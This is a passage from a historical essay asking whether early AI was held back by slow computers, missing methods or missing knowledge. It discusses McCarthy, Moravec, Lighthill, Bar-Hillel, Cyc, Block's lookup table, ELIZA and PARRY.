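Moravec dated his essay on raw power 12 May 1976. Seventeen days later, McCarthy filed a page of criticisms of it on the Stanford computer. That page, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), contains an early version of the slow-program argument, possibly the first.

He used Moravec's own figures of 160 seconds for one simple operation on a million-pixel picture and a thousand such operations for each picture. A full analysis of one picture should therefore take

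$$160 \times 1{,}000 = 160{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 44 hours. McCarthy put the time on the newer KL10, which was about five times as fast, at 32,000 seconds, or just under nine hours. He pointed out that Moravec had already used several times 160,000 seconds of computer time. The brute-force solution to vision, he concluded, "should be demonstrable".

A researcher who had a working method and lacked only speed could have run the program over a weekend and shown the result. Nobody had shown such a result for vision, so it seems nobody had a working method for it.

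Moravec's case was vulnerable here because he had estimated the amount of computation without knowing what most of it was. Physiologists had identified only some of the first operations. He had inferred the rest from the thickness of the cortex, and no programmer could have written them from that. McCarthy said it was "simply false" that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems.

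Even if a million-pixel picture left no room in memory for the program, as Moravec could have objected, a programmer could have kept the picture on disk and processed it in strips. This would have taken longer but given the same answer. Sight also depends on movement, as Moravec could have pointed out, but a KL10 could have processed one second of sight, at ten pictures a second, in less than four days.

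McCarthy also disputed Moravec's estimate of how much computation vision requires. Moravec had reduced it by a factor of 16 to allow for operations that a program could skip, but McCarthy wanted a much larger reduction. If a good method can skip most of the work, we can't calculate how much computing power vision needs until we know the method. An estimate based on the brain applies only to the method the brain uses.

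He saw no guarantee that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even on a computer a billion times as powerful, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that existing computers, with good enough programs, could achieve human-level intelligence and "perhaps" human-level vision.

Moravec's robot cart later gave a slow, partial demonstration, but it only had to locate obstacles, not recognise them.

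### Insects and inefficient brains

Another way to test whether power or method is missing is to choose an animal so simple that computers already have enough power to match it. Wiley (2008), in *How Smart Can an Apple IIe Be?*, tried this with insects and spiders, which he treated as equivalent. He rated his desktop computer at about 10,000 MIPS. By his reading, Moravec put a spider's brain at 10 to 100 MIPS, the inventor Ray Kurzweil at about 1,000 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom at perhaps 100,000. The computer had more than enough power by two of the three estimates, but it could not behave like an insect, and Wiley did not think anyone knew how to make it do so.

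Wiley imagined a visitor from thirty years in the future who sits down at the same computer and types in the right program. Anyone else in the room could have done the same if they had known what to type. He expected people to discover one day that they could have built intelligent machines decades earlier.

The test is good in principle, but he had not run it. Nobody had built the robot housefly he described, with its tens of thousands of sensors, and he offered a simulated insect only as an alternative. If few researchers have tried to program a complete insect, the lack of one is weak evidence that they couldn't program it.

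Wiley also argued that estimates based on brains are too high. Evolution improves a design in small steps, and each step has to work, so it can get stuck with an early mistake. In the human eye, the nerves lie in front of the light-sensitive cells and block some of the light. Evolution can't turn the retina round gradually, because a retina facing sideways would be useless. Squid and octopuses evolved their eyes separately and have the better arrangement. Wiley suspected that brains are full of similar mistakes, so that they carry out poor procedures very well.

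McCarthy had made a related point in 1976, when he wrote that evolution could not produce every possible design. Moravec thought that natural selection keeps nervous systems efficient because unnecessary nerve cells use up energy. Yet he also wrote that something equivalent to a human being could presumably be built vastly smaller and more efficient. So Moravec and his critics agreed that a more efficient method probably existed, but disagreed about whether researchers should look for it directly or start with a less efficient one and improve it.

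### Fast but wrong, right but slow

A fast computer can still fail to solve a problem if its method is wrong. *For Computers, Smart Is Not the Same Thing as Fast*, an article on Mind Matters, a website sceptical of machine intelligence, describes two computers that try to solve x + 2 = 5 by testing one number after another. One is the world's fastest supercomputer, but it tests only negative numbers, so it never finds the answer. The other is a pocket calculator, which starts at zero, counts up by one, and reaches 3 on its fourth attempt.

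Making the supercomputer faster would only let it try more wrong numbers. Giving it the calculator's program would solve the problem at once, and then its speed would be useful. But someone who didn't know the program might watch the supercomputer for a week and conclude that it needed more time, because a search that will never succeed can look the same from the outside as one that hasn't finished.

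Claude Shannon, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, described the opposite case in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). In principle, a computer can play perfect chess by listing every legal move, every reply to each, and so on until every possible game has ended in a win, a loss or a draw. It then works backwards, assuming that each player always chooses their best move, to find the best first move.

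Shannon estimated that a player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by White and one by Black can go about a thousand ways. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs of moves, which gives

$$(10^3)^{40} = 10^{120}$$

possible games. A computer that examined a million games a second would need more than 10¹⁰⁶ years to choose its first move. If it were a billion times faster, it would still need more than 10⁹⁷ years.

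Strictly speaking, a program that searches every possible line of play to the end of a chess game lacks only speed. But nobody will ever build a computer fast enough to run it, so a chess program needs another method. Shannon suggested looking only a few moves ahead and estimating how good the resulting positions were. A shortage of speed is therefore clearly different from a shortage of method only when a computer that could realistically be built would be fast enough.

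Both examples are also easier than conversation in one respect. A computer can check whether 3 + 2 = 5 or whether a king is in checkmate, but no early program could check whether a reply made sense.

### The combinatorial explosion

If a program has *b* options at each step and its computer becomes *S* times as fast, the number of extra steps it can look ahead in the same time is

$$\frac{\log S}{\log b}$$

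In a search with ten options at each step, a computer a million times as fast looks only six steps further ahead. In chess, with 30 options in a position, it looks about four steps further, which is two moves for each player. The 100,000-fold increase in computing power that Moravec said AI had missed would have let the ten-option search look five steps further.

A better method can achieve much more than a faster computer. Suppose a computer can examine a million sequences. With ten options at each step, it can look six steps ahead. If the programmer finds a rule that discards seven of the ten options without ever discarding the right one, the same computer can look 12 steps ahead, because 3¹² is only about 530,000. Without the rule, it would have to run a million times as fast to look that far ahead. But such a rule is hard to find, because it requires understanding the problem.

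James Lighthill made the combinatorial explosion central to the report that led Britain to cut its AI funding. The Science Research Council had asked him for an outsider's opinion while researchers in Edinburgh were pressing it to buy them a PDP-10 computer. In his survey for the *Lighthill Report* (1973), written after two months of reading and discussion, he picked out one general cause for the disappointments of the previous 25 years. He wrote that researchers had failed to recognise how explosively the number of combinations grows when a program has to combine items from a larger store of knowledge.

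His clearest example was theorem proving. In the 1950s logicians' results had suggested procedures that, like Shannon's for chess, would work in principle. Given enough time, they would find a proof of any provable statement in a certain kind of logic. Lighthill reported that the researchers most involved now blamed the combinatorial explosion for "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". He thought the explosion affected learning too. Programs that got better at recognizing spoken words by listening to more speakers seemed feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits.

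But Lighthill also thought the machines were inadequate. He listed limited computer power among the reasons robots worked only in small artificial settings, such as a table top with coloured blocks. He found it discouraging that computers took so long to tell ordinary objects apart, and he said that using natural language with even a very small store of knowledge required very large computer capacity as well as programming skill. He argued that more power would achieve little without better methods, and that the successful methods each depended on extensive human knowledge of a narrow subject.

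McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, objected that Lighthill was treating the combinatorial explosion as a recent discovery. He wrote that AI researchers had recognised it from the beginning and usually called a device for reducing it a "heuristic". Turing's 1950 paper supports him. Turing noted that a machine reasoning by logic can take a very large number of permitted steps at every stage, and that its choices make the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner". A poor choice wastes time but doesn't make the reasoning invalid.

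McCarthy accepted that some people had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems, but he also described a more serious mistake. Every so often, an AI researcher invented a general scheme that would supposedly handle any problem once someone supplied the facts. Examples included the General Problem Solver, a program by Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw, and the programming language Planner. The inventors' confidence led to published predictions about what computers would achieve and when. McCarthy wrote that computers might have met these goals if the inventors had been right about their schemes. He blamed the schemes for the failed forecasts and did not mention slow computers.

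The explosion also affects language, although it is less of an obstacle there than in chess. Take a sentence of ten words, each with three possible meanings. It has

$$3^{10} = 59{,}049$$

possible readings. If a 1-MIPS computer spent a thousand instructions on each reading, it would get through them all in about a minute. The difficulty is in recognising which reading the speaker meant. A faster computer would produce the list sooner, but the program would still have to choose from it.

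### Dreyfus and Deutsch

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought AI researchers were using the wrong kind of method. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that they wrongly assumed people think by applying explicit rules to separate facts. In his view, a good chess player first sees which part of the board matters, and only then works through a few possible lines of play. A listener understands a word from the situation, usually without noticing that it has other meanings. He compared researchers' claims of progress to those of a man who climbs a tree and says he is getting closer to the moon. If people think the way Dreyfus described, making a rule-following program faster or giving it more rules will not bring it much closer to human intelligence.

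Dreyfus's argument would explain why techniques that succeeded in demonstrations so often failed on larger problems. But he was describing how people do things, and a machine may do them differently. Chess programs that examined enormous numbers of moves eventually beat every human player. Neural networks later learned to work out what words mean from their context without explicit rules. Their success supports his criticism of rules but counts against his doubts about digital computers.

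David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, wrote the boldest version of the missing-idea argument, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form. He claimed that research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, had made no progress in six decades, and that in 2012 nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been.

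He had no doubt that it was possible. According to the principle of the universality of computation, a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical object, including a brain, in as much detail as we like. The slow-program argument relies on the same principle. If any general-purpose computer can do what a brain does, then a slow one with enough memory can do it too, and what is missing must be the program.

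Deutsch thought the obstacle was philosophical. In his view, people differ from other animals because they can create new explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. He took this account of knowledge from the philosopher Karl Popper, and thought that programmers who did not accept it could not even say what an AGI should do. He said that expecting a machine to turn experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas was like treating infectious diseases by balancing the body's humours.

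He also argued that the solution could not be very complicated. Humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the information needed for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He therefore found it plausible that a single idea was missing, although it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever".

The argument from DNA proves less than he suggests. The human differences work only together with everything a chimpanzee's brain already does, and nobody in 2012 could program that either. Brain size is also one of the differences. Moravec noted in 1976 that a chimpanzee's brain is about a third as big as a human's, and a small change in DNA might make a brain grow larger. The same evidence could support the view that computing power was missing.

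Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had helped to popularise the term AGI, answered Deutsch in *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2012). He agreed that AGI was possible but did not think philosophy was holding it up. He argued instead that the hardware had been too weak until recently, that the field had received little money, and that researchers had not yet worked out how to combine the many parts of an intelligent system so that they helped one another.

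Today's programs can write software and hold a conversation, and researchers built them by training networks on examples and rewards, which is close to the approach Deutsch ridiculed. He could still say that such programs do not create explanations in his sense. But ordinary conversation was the most visible thing early AI had failed to achieve, and researchers achieved it without first settling the theory of knowledge.

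### When slowness hides the answer

The slow-program argument assumes that we can separate how fast a machine thinks from how well it thinks. The philosopher Daniel Dennett denied this in *Fast Thinking* (1987), a reply to John Searle. Searle had imagined a man in a room who understands no Chinese but answers questions in it by following written rules, and concluded that a computer running a program does not understand anything either. Dennett argued that speed is an essential part of intelligence. An animal or machine that can't work out which changes in its surroundings matter while it still has time to respond isn't intelligent in any practical sense, however complex it is.

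The objection that speed matters is strong for robots, since a car must recognise a pedestrian in time to avoid them. It is much weaker for typed conversation. People used to discuss philosophy by letter and wait weeks for a reply, and they did not think less of each other's intelligence. If an early program had produced thoughtful answers, people would have recognised it as a triumph even if each answer took weeks.

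However, no one will wait indefinitely for a reply. The table shows how long a 1-MIPS computer would take to produce a reply that takes a faster computer ten seconds, assuming it had enough memory.

| Speed needed for a ten-second reply | Time on a 1-MIPS computer |
|---|---|
| 100 MIPS | 17 minutes |
| 10,000 MIPS | 28 hours |
| 1 million MIPS (Sandberg's lower figure for the brain, from neuron counts) | 4 months |
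| 100 million MIPS (Moravec's figure for the brain) | 32 years |

A researcher could have demonstrated a program from either of the first two rows, and nobody did. This is good evidence that nobody had a method for conversation that needed no more than about 10,000 MIPS and fit in the available memory. It is much weaker evidence that nobody had a method that needed as much computation as a brain. Nobody would have waited 32 years for a single reply, so we would expect no demonstration whether or not anyone knew of such a method.

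The argument has a larger weakness. It applies only to a method that somebody already has, so it can reveal a shortage of compute for running a program but not for developing one. By McCarthy's own figures, a KA10 would take 160,000 seconds to analyze one picture, which a patient researcher could manage. But if he had to test a thousand versions of the program on one picture each before he found one that worked, the tests would take five years on a KA10, one year on a KL10, or ten years with a tenth of a shared KL10. Moravec had used several times 160,000 seconds of computer time, which was enough for a few such tests.

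Turing's plan for a child machine would have faced the same difficulty. He did not expect the first machine to be a good one, so the experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, then change the program and teach the next. He called the task mainly one of programming, but this kind of programming would require a computer to run through one education after another.

Moravec's 1976 essay also suggests why slow machines could make good methods harder to find. Suppose that a design has 20 parts and that there are ten options for each. Testing every combination would take 10²⁰ trials. If an engineer designs it in five groups of four parts and perfects one group at a time, the groups take only

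$$5 \times 10^4 = 50{,}000$$

trials, plus some work to fit them together. The result will probably be clumsier and need more parts than the best possible design. But someone whose computer is too slow to run the clumsy program has to look for an efficient one from the start, which is a far longer search.

McCarthy might have answered that good theory reduces the number of trials needed. A researcher can sometimes work out on paper that seven options in ten are useless, and he presumably expected this kind of discovery from his Newtons and Einsteins. But in the same note where he told Moravec to demonstrate his brute-force solution, McCarthy also wrote that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase in processing power" that Moravec proposed.

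## The case that knowledge and data were missing

A program can answer promptly but wrongly either because it knows too little or because its procedure is bad, and we can't use the slow-program argument to tell which. To find out, someone would have to add knowledge to the same program on the same computer and see whether its answers improved. Researchers who thought early AI lacked knowledge tried this, first by typing in facts and later by collecting text for programs to learn from.

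### The box in the pen

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel began working on machine translation at MIT in 1951. By the end of the decade he thought its main aim, fully automatic translation as good as a person's, was out of reach. The argument in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) rests on a story about a boy called John, who looks for his toy box and finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen."

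"Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. In a sentence about a toy box in a pen, readers choose the enclosure at once because they know the box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. A dictionary lists both meanings, and the grammar of the sentence is the same with either.

Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research on machine translation, had suggested that the meaning of any word would become clear if one looked at enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel answered that this was true only for a reader who already knew about the world. Even a machine that could store and analyse a whole book would fail, because the story doesn't give the sizes of pens and boxes.

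A program also cannot choose the right meaning of "pen" just by noting which words tend to occur together. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, but only the first is about a writing pen. A program that chose the writing tool whenever the word "inkstand" appeared nearby would get the second sentence wrong.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why they couldn't just give the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People work out such facts when they need them, but Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine infer what a person would in the same situation. His objection was therefore partly about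 method, since an encyclopedia is of little use to a program that can't find or infer the relevant fact.

He admitted that he didn't know how often such sentences occurred, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But he thought researchers underestimated the difficulty of the words their programs left unresolved. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four, only

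$$3^4 = 81$$

renderings remain. Nearly all the work seems to be done, but those four words are the hard ones, and he expected them to take many times the effort of the rest.

Bar-Hillel (1962) went further, writing that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of a qualified human translator, despite all the progress in hardware, programming and linguistics. He was too pessimistic, since current language models choose the right meaning of "pen". His example may have been in their training data, but they also handle new sentences of the same kind. However, they learned to do this from enormous amounts of text, and Bar-Hillel had half expected that learning would be necessary. In his survey of the field, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he doubted that machines unable to learn "in a sophisticated sense of this word" would ever translate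 consistently well.

### Common sense and expert knowledge

McCarthy had begun working on the same problem in 1958 with his paper *Programs with Common Sense*. He proposed a program that people could instruct by giving it facts written in logic. From the facts that its user was at his desk, that his car was at home and that he wanted to be at the airport, the program should deduce that he ought to walk to the car and drive. McCarthy believed that methods were missing, but much of what he wanted was a method for writing down ordinary knowledge.

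Edward Feigenbaum, who had helped to build Dendral at Stanford, argued in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) that a program's ability to solve problems comes mainly from its specialist knowledge, and much less from the power of its general reasoning method.

Mycin, a Stanford program that advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis, is good evidence that knowledge was missing. It used a simple procedure, asking questions about a patient and matching the answers against if-then rules. Yet McCarthy (1983), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, reported that it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists who had to work in the same way. Researchers could also fill its framework, called Emycin, with rules for another subject, such as lung disease. Without rules, the same framework on the same computer could diagnose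 nothing, so knowledge was a binding constraint for a narrow task like this.

Mycin had no knowledge outside its subject and relied on the doctor for common sense. If a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die first from loss of fluids. Mycin could not represent death, or even illness, and it could not predict when a patient would be well enough to go home.

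One more rule would have fixed the advice on cholera, but McCarthy doubted that adding rules would ever produce common sense, because an if-then rule typically ties a fact to only one use. People who know that objects often make a noise when they collide can use that one fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, to explain one they have heard, or to predict that a dog will bark when an intruder steps on the gravel.

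New facts can also overturn a sensible conclusion. Someone who knows that a colleague has a car may decide to ask for a lift, drop the idea on hearing that the car is being repaired, and take it up again on learning that it will be ready in half an hour. In standard logic, adding a fact never removes a conclusion. Researchers had been developing logics that allow conclusions to be withdrawn since the mid-1970s, but McCarthy said that formalising common sense had proved very difficult. People had plenty of everyday knowledge to give to computers but lacked a good way to write it down.

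### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, another AI researcher from Stanford, thought the field should start writing down everyday knowledge anyway. In 1984 he began the Cyc project at MCC in Austin, Texas, a research consortium of American technology companies. His staff would enter by hand, in formal logic, the facts that encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. Lenat expected Cyc to eventually hold enough knowledge to understand ordinary text, and then to learn most of the rest by reading.

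The work continued for decades, moving to a separate company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s, and took well over a thousand person-years. In a 2022 history of the project, Lenat put its size at 30 million rules. If each rule took up 100 bytes, a program on a PDP-10 would have had room for about 12,000.

Cyc could explain its conclusions step by step, and it found some customers, including the Cleveland Clinic, which used it to turn medical researchers' questions into searches of patient records. Lenat had planned for it to learn mainly by reading, but it never did, and it never became a program that could converse about anything. Its size also caused the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had warned about. A general theorem prover was too slow with so many rules to combine, so the staff wrote more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules.

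Computers became thousands of times faster while Cyc was growing, so its disappointing results are hard to blame on slow machines. The results suggest that a lot of hand-written knowledge was not enough either, at least in the form Lenat chose. But Cyc was only one project, and its supporters could say it was still incomplete.

### A table of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses using stored knowledge alone. It holds a table with a sensible reply to anything a judge could type at any point in a conversation of up to an hour. When the judge types something, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. Block concluded that such a machine would pass Turing's test but have "the intelligence of a toaster".

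The procedure is trivial and needs very little calculation, so neither method nor speed is a problem. The size of the table is. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, limited the judge to 500 characters at a time. Using 95 different characters, the judge could type about 10⁹⁸⁹ different messages, nearly all of them gibberish. McDermott therefore restricted the judge mostly to the 10,000 commonest words, which left about 10³⁶⁷ messages. A conversation with fifty exchanges could then go

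$$(10^{367})^{50} = 10^{18{,}350}$$

different ways. McDermott's paper gives 10¹⁷'⁵⁰⁰, which doesn't quite follow from his own figures, but either number is far too large. Even the replies to the judge's first message would not fit in the observable universe, which has a volume of only about 10¹⁸⁵ in Planck units, the tiny natural units of physics.

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, worked out how long a conversation the largest possible table could cover. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, estimated that the universe can store at most 10¹²⁰ bits, and raised this to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of plausible texts. The table would run out after about

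$$\log_2 10^{200} \approx 664$$

characters, which is less than a minute of speech. A machine that can talk sensibly about anything for longer than that must be working out some of its replies.

Very simple methods can replace a huge amount of stored knowledge. A judge might tell the machine that his name is Pradeep and later ask it to recall the name. Block's table needs a separate set of entries for every possible name, while an ordinary program stores the name in one memory location and uses the same instructions whatever the name is. McDermott gave this example to show that such shortcuts break the rules of Block's thought experiment, and he doubted that a few of them would make the table manageable.

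McDermott also asked who would fill the table. Block had imagined programmers writing the replies. McDermott compared them to a crowd of actors who each prepare an answer to one possible message, with the judge seeing only the answer that fits the message sent. The judge is then talking to the actors after a short delay. If the actors prepare two messages ahead, or fifty, the delay is longer, but the replies still come from people.

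McDermott suggested filling the table automatically instead. A program that could converse like a person, but only ran for an hour, would have a finite number of possible states. Another program could in principle work out its reply to every possible series of messages and store them all. McDermott concluded that the table might be as intelligent as the original program. Either way, the table gets its knowledge from something that can already converse, and filling it automatically would take an impossible amount of development compute.

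### From a million words to trillions

A program can also learn from text that people have written for other purposes. In the 1960s very little of this text was machine-readable. The best-known collection was the Brown corpus, which Henry Kučera and W. Nelson Francis compiled at Brown University from 500 samples of American prose published in 1961. It contained about a million words.

Someone had to type in every word. In his 1960 survey, Bar-Hillel put the cost of typing Russian text at a quarter of a cent a word, but thought half a cent might be more realistic. At those prices, a million words would cost $2,500 to $5,000, and a trillion would cost $2.5 billion to $5 billion. He put all American spending on machine translation research in 1958 at about $1.5 million, enough to type 300 to 600 million words.

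A collection a hundred times the size of the Brown corpus was therefore expensive but possible. Most researchers had no method that could use it well, and Bar-Hillel thought they were already wasting time on language statistics. He saw no reason to derive grammar from text when they could start from an existing grammar book and correct it.

The internet later gave researchers text they didn't have to type in themselves. In 2006 Google released counts of word sequences from about a trillion words of web pages. Three of its researchers, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009) that simple models with a lot of data do better than elaborate models with less. They noted that the web text was full of errors and lacked the Brown corpus's careful grammatical labels, but was a million times larger. They thought speech recognition and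 translation had advanced furthest because people produce transcripts and translations in their ordinary work, which gave programs plenty of examples to learn from.

"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" described the best methods of 2009 well, but those methods could not produce a good conversation even with a trillion words of text. Language models that could came more than a decade later, after researchers had found better neural networks and had far more computing power and text to train them. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

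### Whether knowledge was a separate limit

Using that much text would itself have required better computers. The table shows how long a 1-MIPS machine would take to go through each collection once if it spent only 1,000 instructions on each word or token. Training a modern language model takes far more instructions per token.

| Collection | Size | Time at 1 MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Brown corpus | 1 million words | 17 minutes |
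| Google's web text | 1 trillion words | 32 years |
| Qwen3's training text | 36 trillion tokens | 1,100 years |

Storage was a problem too. At six characters a word, a trillion words would fill 48,000 disk drives of 125 megabytes each. Turing had allowed 125 megabytes for the whole imitation game. Even hand-entered knowledge had to fit in memory, which is one reason Ross Quillian's language program of the 1960s had a small vocabulary.

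How much text a program needs also depends on how it learns. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition for language models trained on little text, limits entrants to 100 million words because a child hears fewer than that by age 13. At Bar-Hillel's prices, typing in 100 million words would have cost 250,000 to 500,000 dollars. Children also learn from what they see and do, and they start with a brain shaped by evolution, so 100 million words may not be enough for a computer. But their example suggests that the need for trillions of words comes from today's methods, and that a better method might need far fewer.

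McCarthy thought that learning had failed for lack of method. He said in 1983 that if anyone had known twenty years earlier how to make a program learn from experience as a person does, it "might be pretty smart by now". Early learning programs could only adjust a few numerical settings. Arthur Samuel's checkers program found good values for its settings, but no combination of values could express certain kinds of strategy. Today's language models also learn by adjusting numbers, but they have billions of them, which require more memory than any early laboratory had.

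Hanson distinguishes fields limited by computer speed from fields limited by knowledge, but tasks within the same field can have different limits. Mycin improved when people gave it more rules and changed nothing else. More text alone, however, would not have produced a program that could converse. A laboratory given a trillion words of text in 1965 would have had no method for learning conversation from them and no computer that could read them all within a career.

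## How the conversation programs failed

A few early programs held typed conversations of a kind, and their makers published transcripts and descriptions of how the programs worked. We can therefore ask what would have changed if each program had run on a machine a thousand times faster with the same stored facts.

### ELIZA

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that answered typed English mostly by rearranging the user's own words. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote it at MIT for an IBM 7094 shared by up to about 30 people. According to *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025), the machine had 32K words of memory for users' programs, ran at about 450,000 clock cycles a second and cost $2.9 million. Weizenbaum gave no response times but said the delays were never intolerable.

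ELIZA consisted of a general program and a separate script, which held keywords and rules for one kind of conversation. Each keyword had one or more templates for taking a sentence apart, and each template had one or more rules for building a reply. One of Weizenbaum's templates was (0 YOU 0 ME), in which each 0 stands for any number of words. It matches the sentence "Some days I think you distrust me," with the first 0 standing for "Some days I think" and the second for "distrust."

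1. The program looks up each word in the script and finds the keyword "you".
2. The template splits the sentence into four parts: "Some days I think", "you", "distrust" and "me".
3. The rule for the reply is WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU. The program puts the third part of the sentence where the 3 stands and discards the first.
4. It prints "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I DISTRUST YOU".

The reply makes sense, although the program has no information about what "distrust" means. But if the user types "It is time for you to help me", the same rule produces "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I TO HELP YOU". The script's author could add a template for that sentence, and another for the next sentence that failed.

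When a sentence contained several keywords, the program used the one its script ranked highest. If there were no keywords, it printed a stock remark such as "Please go on", or sometimes returned to an earlier subject. For example, if a user had typed "My brother sold the house", it might later print "EARLIER YOU SAID YOUR BROTHER SOLD THE HOUSE". It discarded everything else, so if a user said he wasn't married and then mentioned his wife, the program could not detect the contradiction.

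All this took very little computation. The program converted each word to a number that identified one of 128 places in a table. No place held more than two keywords, so the program could check a ten-word sentence against the whole script with at most twenty comparisons. The largest script Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50 keywords.

Weizenbaum did not test ELIZA formally, but he reported that some users were very hard to convince that it wasn't human. His best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who mainly reflects patients' remarks back to them. He chose this role because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking.

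There is fairly direct evidence that faster hardware would not have made ELIZA better at conversation. Lane and colleagues recovered an early version of the original code from Weizenbaum's papers and ran it on modern computers, using software that imitates the 7094. With the published script, ELIZA reproduced the conversation from the 1966 paper except in two places, where this version lacked a feature. It also crashed when someone typed "you are 999 today". A current 4-gigahertz processor has a clock about 9,000 times as fast as the 7094's, but the program still follows the same rules.

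Weizenbaum thought the ELIZA program itself limited what it could "understand", whatever script it was given, so adding knowledge to the script would not have been enough. He wanted a program that could draw valid conclusions from what people told it. Such a program would have to store selected parts of their remarks, and he saw that deciding what to select was a large part of the problem. He mentioned the usual need to save computer time and storage, and he let keywords share rules partly for that reason, but he didn't suggest in his paper that a bigger machine would have improved the replies.

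### PARRY

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, wanted a program that would respond to an interviewer as a paranoid patient does. *Artificial Paranoia* (Colby, Weber and Hilf, 1971) described the first version of this program, which became known as PARRY. It ran on the AI laboratory's time-shared PDP-6/10 system and used 35K of memory, including 14K for data. If K means 1,024 machine words here, as it usually did, the program needed about a seventh of the memory a PDP-10 program could address.

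Colby's group made the imaginary patient a single 28-year-old post office clerk who bet on horses. He had attacked a bookmaker for refusing to pay him, and now believed that gangsters might take revenge. The program searched each typed sentence for words and patterns in a fixed order. It looked first for a suggestion that the patient was mentally ill, then for a mention of his delusion, then for sensitive subjects such as his looks or family, and then for topics such as horse racing that could lead to the delusion.

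The program used what it found to adjust three numbers, for fear, anger and mistrust, each on a scale from 0 to 20. An insult raised anger by a fraction *r* of the distance left to the top of the scale:

$$A_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{old}} + r\,(20 - A_{\text{old}})$$

If *r* is 0.5, a first insult raises anger from 0 to 10, and a second immediately afterwards would raise it to 15. After each exchange, anger fell by 1 point, fear by 0.3 and mistrust by only 0.05. The program then picked a reply, usually ready-made, from a list that suited both the remark and the mood.

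Suppose an interviewer types "You are mentally ill". The program classifies this as an insult, raises a number representing anger and might print "Do you know what you are doing?" If the interviewer then asks something harmless, the number will still be high and can affect the tone of the next reply, so the simulated patient seems to remember the insult even though the program has kept only the number.

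Colby and colleagues admitted that the program could not analyse grammar. But they pointed out that a paranoid person also tends to react to certain words regardless of context, and keeps returning to the same subject. When the program recognised nothing in the interviewer's words, it could ask what the interviewer meant or go back to its story about gangsters, and either response also looked like a symptom.

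Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1974) describes a test in which eight psychiatrists each interviewed a real patient and PARRY by teletype, without knowing that either might be a computer. Only three patients took part, one of them six times. An assistant corrected the psychiatrists' spelling before PARRY received their messages, because small errors confused the program. In one interview, a psychiatrist noticed that a reply about gangsters did not follow from his question, and guessed that the patient had become too defensive to answer directly.

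Colby and Hilf then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and told them that one of each pair came from a computer (*Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, 1972). Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51 per cent) correctly identified the patient. They repeated the test with 100 computer scientists, and 32 of the 67 who replied (48 per cent) were right. Popular accounts sometimes confuse the two groups. History of Information, for example, gives 48 per cent as the psychiatrists' score.

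Both results are close to guessing. Colby's chapter also describes an experiment in which his group made a version of PARRY that chose its replies at random, whatever the interviewer had typed. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and the researchers sent the transcripts to 200 more. Of the 69 who replied, 34 (49 per cent) correctly told the program from a patient. The judges did no better with the random replies than with the real program's. Colby concluded that if a random model could pass the test, the test was weak.

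He learned more by asking psychiatrists to rate the replies on twelve scales. They rated PARRY higher than the patients on failure to understand language, disordered thought and bizarreness, and rated the random version higher still. So psychiatrists could see differences when asked about particular qualities, even though they couldn't tell PARRY from a human patient.

Colby and Hilf accepted that the 1971 program would fail if expert judges conducted the interviews themselves and knew what they were looking for. Colby's group later tried a test of this kind with an improved version. Ten psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a patient, and five told them apart. That is a better result for PARRY, but ten judges are very few. Even if psychiatrists could identify the patient three times in four, five or fewer in a panel of ten would be right about 8 per cent of the time.

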